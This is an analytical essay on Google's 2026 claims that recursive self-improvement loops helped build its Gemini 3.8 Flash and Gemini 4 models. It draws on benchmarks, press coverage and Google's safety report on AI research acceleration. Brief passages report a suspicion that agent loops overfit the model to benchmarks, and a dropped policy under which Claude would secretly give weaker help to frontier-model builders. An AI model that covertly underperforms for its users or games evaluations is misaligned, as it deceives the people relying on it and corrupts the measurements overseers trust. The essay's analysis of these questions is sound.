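The same article called the model itself dumb but very hardworking. 量子位 observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to finish tasks in fewer steps, while Google was using more and more, probably to make up for a lack of intelligence. The writer doubted that this trick would return Google to the top tier and preferred to wait for Pro. This criticism is compatible with taking Yao seriously, because if loops taught Flash to keep checking its work, that would be a real though limited improvement made by AI.

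量子位 also relayed one user's more damaging suspicion that Google had tuned the model to familiar benchmarks, because it did badly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal released only in late August. An agent loop could cause this unintentionally, since a loop that keeps every change that raises the score will also keep changes that help only on the test. But new editions of a test are usually harder for every model. Google reported 89.4% for 3.8 Flash on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Fame Systems' *Gemini 3.8 Flash and Flash Cyber* (2026). On version 4.0, Anthropic reported only 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models then on sale. To support the suspicion, the user would have to show that Flash's score fell much more between versions than its rivals' scores did.

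The closest thing to direct criticism came from the business news outlet Yicai. In *谷歌又发新模型，Meta AI负责人“挑衅”：Gemini是谁啊？*, 刘 (2026) quoted Yao, explained what RSI means, and remarked in a single clause that Google hadn't elaborated on it in its blog post. That lack of detail is the most important objection to the claim.

i-SCOOP took the loops most seriously. It described them, together with the cybersecurity training, as Google's "engine for general progress," and predicted that if this flywheel holds, the gap between cheap models and flagships will keep shrinking. The "if" is important, because a flywheel needs each turn to help the next, and i-SCOOP's evidence was mainly the pace of releases. The gap can also shrink for a less encouraging reason. Google's own Flash models were catching up with its Pro line partly because it had stopped releasing new Pro models.

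None of these writers called the claim marketing. Google had a motive to exaggerate, since Google DeepMind's strategy chief had told a conference a month earlier that the industry's spending depended on RSI, but that doesn't show that it did.

Other writers who follow the subject closely didn't address the claim. Willison's *llm-gemini 0.34* (2026), published on release day, called Flash "fast, cheap, and competent" at web programming. He had asked it for a "cool thing in html" and got one in 13 seconds for 1.8 cents. He didn't mention the loops, although his blog has a tag for RSI. As of 6 September, he had used the tag three times, twice for Anthropic and once for OpenAI.

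OpenAI and Anthropic had given Willison more to write about. OpenAI had published a chart of how much its median researcher spent on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. Willison could guess from the jump in late July that researchers had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had announced in June that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give less effective help to people building frontier models, then dropped the policy after researchers objected. Google's sentence contained no number to interpret and no policy to oppose, which probably explains much of the silence about it.

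In its section on Gemini, Latent Space's *Muse Spark 1.3 matches GPT-5.6-Sol* (2026) discussed the cybersecurity model's test results and developers' complaints about Google's coding tools and account bans, but not the self-improvement loops. Lack of interest in RSI doesn't explain the omission, since the newsletter's issue covering 3.8 Flash also pointed readers to a tool for understanding self-improvement workflows.

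### "gemini who?"

The remark that drew the most attention came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on X, "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" Meta released its Muse Spark 1.3 model on the same day as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Muse Spark scored higher than every Google model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Shao reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's best model on the index, ranked tenth. Latent Space put Muse Spark third and gave Meta the headline.

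Wang had an obvious interest in the comparison, and 刘 wrote that some users found the post petty and that developers hadn't yet tried Muse Spark on real work. But many people without a rival product also thought Google was behind. In Gizmodo, Pearl (2026), in *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping*, described the "popular narrative" that Google finished 2025 in the lead and then fell behind when coding agents became the trend of 2026. Android Authority wrote that new frontier models were "nowhere in sight." Shao reported that the missing flagship had led many industry insiders to ask whether Google could still catch up.

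Some commentators were more generous. Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154*, saw Google "inching back into the frontier race." The Register's headline, included in a list of links in hlrnet's *With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google reminds everyone it’s still in the race*, made much the same point. Wang's post and these verdicts are about Google's competitive position, not how Google built the model.

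The best reply to Wang is that a ranking by capability ignores cost. Artificial Analysis found that Flash was the cheapest model at its level. Although Flash placed tenth, its score of 59 was only four points below that of Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. On Arena, where users compare models, Flash entered the text ranking in seventh place, ahead of Opus 5, but was only 14th for agents.

This reply works less well against Meta than against Anthropic or OpenAI. Muse Spark was cheap too, and Meta cut the price by more than 90% for customers who let it train on their data, Latent Space reported. A low price also doesn't help a customer whose task is beyond the model. The summary of APPSO's *Gemini 3.8 Flash 来了，结果惨遭对手嘲讽* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, put Flash's cost at a fifteenth of Opus 5's. But in a test scene of New York City, Flash placed six trees and Opus placed 1,840.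 Flash also ignored several explicit instructions and added unrequested features.

For the RSI claim, the index is useful mainly for checking whether Google was at the forefront. It is an imperfect check, because a rank measures how good a model is at one moment, while self-improvement is about how fast models get better. Flash did improve quickly, from 52 points with version 3.6 to 59 with version 3.8 in 43 days. But Google's rivals were also using AI to build AI, and several of them had better models to do it with. Tenth place is therefore a reason to doubt that Google was leading, though it is much weaker evidence about whether its self-improvement loops worked.

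### Why Google might have started with Flash

Shao offered three possible explanations for what Google was doing, the first being that self-improvement methods may work better on Flash than on the larger Pro models. APPSO was more confident and described a new way of developing models at Google, in which new abilities in agents, reinforcement learning and tool use appear first on Flash because it is smaller and cheaper to change.

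AI researchers routinely try a method on a small model first, so it wouldn't be a sign of weakness if Google did the same. The people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said only that Flash takes less computing power to modify, which doesn't show that a given change would help a large model as much as a small one. A small model may have more to gain, because it starts further behind and can learn from a larger teacher. If so, Google could make rapid progress with Flash and then find that the same loops did little for Pro.

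The best reply to this explanation is that much of a loop's output should be reusable. If agents wrote practice tasks for Flash, with programs to check the answers, Google could give the same tasks to Pro with little extra work. A repaired grading program would also help both models. Other outputs are more specific to one model. A task that Flash solves half the time is good training material for Flash, but a stronger model may solve it every time and learn nothing from it.

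HarnessDev, a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, suggests that such gains carry over only in part. Each of six models started with a weak version of the software that runs an agent, built a better one, and then improved it using feedback from real tasks. According to Latent Space's summary, the self-improvement helped, but the gains were unstable, depended on the model and transferred only partially. The models themselves did not change, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what would happen with Gemini.

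Shao's second explanation is commercial. Pichai had praised the Flash "workhorse" models for balancing ability against price. Developers' use of Google's models had grown by more than a third in a quarter, a rate that would more than triple it in a year, while computing power remained scarce. A company in that position can serve more customers by making its cheap model good enough for work that used to need an expensive one. Flash's effort settings also let customers pay for extra thinking only when they need it.

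刘 thought the missing flagship had made this more urgent, because Flash had to remain the fast, cheap option and also take on the complex tasks that would normally go to Pro. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* saw an advantage in releasing a new Flash every three weeks, because it gave Google more time to finish 3.5 Pro.

The commercial explanation is partly convincing, but it can't explain why Google promised Pro for June and then kept testing and rejecting candidates. If Google had decided Flash was the better business, it could have said so and avoided months of bad press. The commercial explanation also doesn't help determine whether the loops worked. Google would have wanted frequent Flash releases either way, which is another reason not to treat their frequency as evidence of self-improvement.

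### Whether self-improvement could put Google back in front

Shao's third and most ambitious explanation is that Google may have hoped to use "RSI-like techniques" to jump ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. This fits Sergey Brin's statement to employees in April that better coding was a step toward AI that improves itself.

A good argument against this hope is that if AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best AI gains the most. Suppose Google and the leading laboratory would otherwise progress at the same rate, but the leader's agents make its research 1.3 times as fast and Google's weaker agents make its research 1.15 times as fast. The gap between them would grow, even though Google's loops work. To catch up, Google would need to get more from its agents than the leader does, or run many more of them.

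The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a related argument in a June thread that Willison quoted. He wrote that Anthropic, by using its own top model for frontier research while restricting others, would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Google couldn't easily use Anthropic's tools instead of its own, since Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Google's lag behind Anthropic in coding therefore lost it customers and left it with weaker agents for building the next Gemini.

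Google did have some advantages. It designs its own chips, Alphabet was spending heavily on data centers, and Flash produced about 300 tokens a second. If the number of agents matters more than the quality of each one, a rich company with a cheap, fast model could do well.

By late October, Google had announced a model that topped a new edition of the index. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, wrote in *AI #192* that Google was "claiming to be fully back," and complained that nobody could use the model yet. A return to first place would show that Shao was right to take the hope seriously, but not that self-improvement was the cause.

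### Whether the missing flagship counts against the claim

Shao mentioned Google's self-improvement claims alongside the missing flagship but didn't argue that its absence undermines them. Many readers will have concluded anyway that if Google had really learned to make AI improve itself, it could have finished its most important model.

The answer depends on how much more likely the delay was if the loops were weak than if they were strong. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Google's loops were powerful and worked on any Gemini model. Suppose also that such loops would have left only a 40% chance of the flagship still being missing in September, compared with 80% without them. Since the flagship was missing, the reader should lower the 30% to

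(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%.

Now suppose something the loops couldn't fix, such as an inadequate base model, held Pro back. Even with excellent loops, the flagship would then have had perhaps a 75% chance of being late, instead of 40%. The same calculation gives about 29%, so the reader has learned almost nothing from the delay.

Some evidence supports the second case. Pichai said in July that the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models. Loops that work on post-training can improve a base model's performance, but they can't replace it with a bigger one. Google was also short of chips, and testing changes to a Pro model takes more of them than testing changes to a smaller model.

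These excuses defend only a modest version of the claim, though. Google may well have had loops that improved Flash's post-training while Pro was stuck for other reasons. But classic RSI has to improve whatever is holding the next generation back. If that was pre-training, the loops weren't yet improving the part that mattered most. If it was a shortage of chips, the loops worked but couldn't produce runaway progress, because more capable agents would still have had to wait for hardware.

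The standard Google used for 3.5 Pro makes the delay harder to interpret. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google rejected candidates because they didn't improve enough over Flash, so Pro's lead mattered rather than its absolute quality. Suppose Flash scores 65 on some test, a Pro candidate scores 70, and Google wants a lead of ten points. If self-improvement loops then raise both scores by eight points, both models are much better, but the lead is still five points and the candidate still falls short of Google's standard.

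The rejected candidates suggest that the loops didn't help Pro much more than they helped Flash, or that any extra help was too small to create a worthwhile lead. This doesn't show that the loops failed on Pro, but it is evidence against a strong form of RSI, in which a more capable model should gain more from the process because it is better at research.

How much the missing flagship counts against the loops also depends on when Google began using them. On 2 September, Google first credited loops with refining a Flash model. If they became useful only in August, they couldn't have prevented the missed releases in June and July, so those delays aren't evidence of how well the loops work. Only the weeks since then would count, and a few weeks isn't long to train and test a large model. If Google had been using the loops since spring, the missing flagship would be much stronger evidence against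 them.

Google hasn't said whether it ever ran the loops on a 3.5 Pro candidate, and none of the commentators reported knowing. That would be the most useful fact to have. If Google did run them, with enough chips, and the candidate still barely beat Flash, the result would seriously weaken the idea that the method works on Gemini models in general. If it never tried, the missing flagship mostly reflects older problems with data, priorities and computing power.

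## Gemini 3.5 Pro's cancellation and the release of Gemini 4

By early December 2026, Google had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, and it does not appear to have confirmed cancelling the model. On 30 September, four weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, Google announced a different flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Google trained Argon on a new base model and published a safety report that assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research. Argon therefore provides better evidence about the September claim than 3.8 Flash.

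### How Gemini 3.5 Pro ended

Little evidence supports the report that Gemini 3.5 Pro was cancelled. The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), published on 1 October, mentioned "the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro" in passing and cited no source.

Better-informed writers were more cautious about saying that Google had cancelled the model. In August SemiAnalysis wrote only that Google might have shelved it. According to IT之家, SemiAnalysis also noted that Google ranked eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index. The Wall Street Journal's report of discarded candidates was also consistent with a project that was still under way. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 wrote in *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026) that the model had kept failing internal tests because it had no clear advantage over OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at jobs such as restructuring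 code across many files.

Google effectively cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, but nobody has established when it decided to do so, or whether it ever made a formal decision. According to 字母榜, Koray Kavukcuoglu said on 24 September that Gemini 4 had reached post-training and that Google would release it as soon as possible instead of waiting until the end of the year. After that, Google had little reason to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro, a flagship from the previous generation.

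Google announced Argon two weeks before most customers could use it. The timing fits SemiAnalysis's guess that Google might promote Gemini 4 early, but doesn't confirm that the company had shelved 3.5 Pro by August.

Google dropped the Pro name too. It now names its flagships after chemical elements, to distinguish their architecture from the lighter Flash line.

### Argon's release in two steps

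Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), presented the model as suited to "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense." The first users, vetted security experts in Google's Fairwind program, received a version without the usual cybersecurity restrictions so that it wouldn't refuse legitimate requests to find and repair weaknesses. The announcement came two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement, according to *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (גינזבורג, 2026), an article on the Israeli site ynet.

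Google opened Argon to developers and businesses on 13 October. It also added the model to the Gemini app and, for paying subscribers, to AI Mode in Search (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*). Argon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both rates were due to double after 30 November, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The doubled rates match those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Flash's introductory price lasts until January, so an Argon token costs more than five times as much as a Flash token in December, up from less than three times in October.

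Argon can write up to a million tokens in one session, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. A million tokens of output would cost $10 at the introductory price and $20 afterwards. The higher limit makes long tasks simpler, but agent loops could already continue beyond one session by saving their notes and starting a new one.

On 15 September a model called "gemini-3.8-flash" appeared on the comparison site Arena and impressed users with drawings about as good as those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 字母榜 reported that Google later confirmed the model was Argon. Praise for 3.8 Flash on Arena from mid-September may therefore refer to Argon, the flagship.

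### Where Argon led and where it trailed

Google's first results covered 18 tests. Argon came first on 12 and tied for first on one. The table shows seven of the tests for which 字母榜 gave rivals' scores.

| Test | Kind of work | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Changes to existing code | 77.9% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
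| Harvey Legal Agent | Legal tasks | 19.6% | 5.4% | |
| CWE-bench v1 | Cybersecurity | 68% | 68% | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a computer terminal | 57.4% | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 55.0% | 65.5% | |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work in a terminal | 57.6% | 68.1% | |

Argon's DeepSWE score was a record, but it beat its two rivals by about four of the test's 113 tasks, and Google's own 3.8 Flash, which scored 73.7%, by about five. That is a small gain for a much more expensive model. Judged on this test alone, Argon might have looked no more worth releasing than the candidates Google rejected for 3.5 Pro. With so many strong models scoring around 74%, the test may also be getting too easy to separate them.

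Argon's largest leads were in office work. It trailed on difficult software engineering and on scientific work in a terminal, which are closer to the work of building the next Gemini. An agent that runs training experiments has to start jobs, read error messages and keep going for hours. The overall count of first places therefore overstates how well suited Argon is to self-improvement.

Argon's result on an Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge is more encouraging for that purpose. When Argon didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 15% of the time and otherwise responded that it didn't know. Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer in 59% of such cases, and Astra in between 45% and 51%. An invented result can send every later experiment in a research loop in the wrong direction, so a model that responds that it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer is safer to leave running.

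Outside checks partly supported Google's claims. On the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Argon scored 53, level with Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but below Opus 5.5. Argon led on 13 of the 19 tests in Google's expanded chart of 13 October. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, found that Google had measured Argon's score itself on ten of those 19 tests. The audit found outside confirmation for one headline claim, that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index of knowledge work. Argon's lead there was 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its chart.

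字母榜 also relayed a report that some Google employees who had tried Argon thought its scores were better than its actual performance. In its headline, the outlet compared the model to a student who does well on exams but less well on the job.

### Three more models and a lead that changed hands

Google followed Argon with three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. All four came out between 13 October and 18 November, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) describes Carbon as a model for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen as one for quick everyday tasks, and Neon as a compromise between them. Neon, the newest of the four, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

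Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days, compared with four Flash models in 106 days. Each new Flash was an improved version of the one before, but the Gemini 4 models serve different needs and Google could have developed them side by side, so their release doesn't amount to four rounds of improvement.

Google led some rankings, but its lead was not secure. Opus 5.5 was ahead of Argon on the Artificial Analysis index from the start. By late October Google had announced a model that topped a new edition of the index, and Faisal wrote that Gemini had retaken first place in some rankings in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called Astra the latest model at the frontier but complained that it had become less useful in many ways, and he still did most of his work with Opus 5.5. He is only one user, but his choice shows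 that people don't always use the model with the highest score.

### A larger base model

Google emphasized Argon's pre-training run, which it said was the largest in the company's history, according to 字母榜. 字母榜's long account of the announcement doesn't mention the kind of agent loops that Google had credited four weeks earlier.

That run had begun by 21 July, so loops that improved Flash during August can't have helped to plan it. They could have helped with Argon's post-training in September, but Google hasn't said whether they did.

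Google spent months trying to make 3.5 Pro good enough, while Argon reached the public 19 days after Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini 4 was in post-training. This contrast suggests that the base model was the problem. Sundar Pichai's call in July for much larger base models implies that 3.5 Pro's was too small.

The comparison is imperfect because Google may have changed its standards as well as its base model, and it had new leadership and more practice at training coding agents. Still, if the larger base was the main reason for the recovery, the loops hadn't solved Google's most expensive problem, since people had decided to build a bigger model and the company had paid for the chips to train it.

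The phrase "self-improvement" returned on the day of Argon's release, in a post about robots titled *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026). The post used it for a robot's actions, which Argon can refine in simulation and then through repeated trials on the robot. The robot gets better at a task such as using a trash bin with a foot pedal, but Argon itself doesn't change.

### Dream-RSI

On 14 September researchers from Google and the universities of Maryland and Virginia published *Dream-RSI* (2026), which describes a self-improvement method for making an agent's search for new solutions less wasteful. 字母榜 reported that Google had used the method to train Argon more efficiently, but it gave no source, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed the claim.

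In such a search, each attempt builds on an earlier one, so the attempts form a tree. A short program called the exploration policy decides which attempt to build on next. The method then alternates between two stages:

1. **Real search.** The policy directs an agent that makes new attempts. An evaluator scores each attempt, and the system stores the whole tree.
2. **"Dreaming."** Another agent rewrites the policy's code and tests every new version on the stored trees. When a version chooses an attempt, the system looks up the result instead of running the experiment again.

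Suppose a search took 150 attempts to find its best result, which lay only ten steps from the start. In the dreaming stage, the agent can look, using almost no resources, for a policy that would have reached it in 20 attempts. According to 字母榜, the method cut the number of calls to the searching agent to about 1/162 on six datasets. That reduction applies to calls to one agent, so it doesn't mean that research went 162 times as fast.

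The system can look up only results that an earlier search produced, so a policy that would have tried something new gets no credit for it in the dreaming stage. The searching agent, the evaluator and the agent that rewrites the policy stay the same throughout, so the process improves the search strategy but not the models that carry it out.

If Google applied this to training, each attempt could have been a small training experiment, and a better policy would have wasted fewer chips. An agent would then have been choosing experiments, which is degree 3 within a narrow area. That would still fall short of the classic idea of RSI, despite the paper's title.

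### What the safety report found

The strongest evidence about self-improvement at Google comes from the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." It also found that AI is starting to automate some components of that work, "but humans remain involved."

This doesn't contradict the September announcement. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of developing AI, and loops could have sped up one stage of Gemini 3.8 Flash's development without making the whole process much faster. But Google published the report about six weeks after it credited the loops with accelerating its models, and the report would have been the place to say if they had transformed its research.

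The report also showed that the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, Faisal wrote. By this measure, Google had nearly reached the goal of Sergey Brin's April memo in five months, but it detected no significant acceleration overall.

Amdahl's law explains how both can be true. Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of the time in a research project, and that heavy AI input makes a change twice as fast. With AI involved in 44% of changes, the project takes

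0.8 + 0.2 × (0.56 + 0.44/2) ≈ 0.956

of the time it would take without AI. With AI involved in 91% of changes, it takes about 0.909. The share of code changes with heavy AI input has more than doubled, but the project is only 5% shorter. The rest of the time goes into deciding what to try, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results.

Google's other figures also describe coding and engineering. In the Reuters report that Slashdot quoted, Google said that teams using Argon in Antigravity, its coding tool, submitted over 35% more agent-written code and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Argon also analyzed performance data from Google's data centers and fixed problems, which freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory. Like AlphaEvolve's savings, these are useful results on tasks where a computer can check the outcome, and they belong to degree 2.

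Google had a reason to be cautious in the safety report, because a finding of substantial acceleration would have put its models at a critical capability level. In a product announcement, it has a reason to emphasize acceleration, because customers and investors like to hear about it. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. The safety report has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but its assessment of AI research has no such section.

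### Kavukcuoglu's interview and the agents' share of computing power

Kavukcuoglu sounded bolder in his interview of 29 November, six weeks after the report. Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) says the Financial Times ran the interview under the headline "Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement." This was the clearest link yet between self-improvement and the Gemini 4 models.

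But Faisal pointed out that the interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement"; the phrase is the newspaper's summary of what he said. Kavukcuoglu also gave no figure for how much the techniques had helped. Posts on social media went further and announced that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cited a fact-check that compared eight such claims with the article and found that the article supported only three.

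Kavukcuoglu's view can be reconciled with the safety report in a few ways. He may have been thinking of the three later models, which Google released after completing the report. Self-improvement could also have made the models better without making the whole research process much faster. Or he may have judged the method more favorably than Google's safety assessors did. He had some reason to do so, because worries about Alphabet's spending on AI had cut its market value by about half a trillion dollars in a single day in October.

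In a less publicized remark on a DeepMind podcast earlier in November, Kavukcuoglu gave more detail about what the agents do. According to Faisal, he described AI agents that control part of the computing power used to train the next generation of Gemini, while people still decide the direction. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) also reported that agents already controlled part of this computing power.

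An agent with its own computing budget probably has to choose which experiments are worth running, and making that choice separates degree 3 from degree 2. In May Kavukcuoglu expected researchers to rely on models in this way within a year, at least for experiments, so the work may be ahead of schedule. How much this matters depends on the share of Google's computing power that agents control, which neither account gives. A share of 2% would mean Google is running a trial, while 30% would mean agents are already making many of its research decisions.

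Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process, because it is wary of losing control of a superintelligent system.
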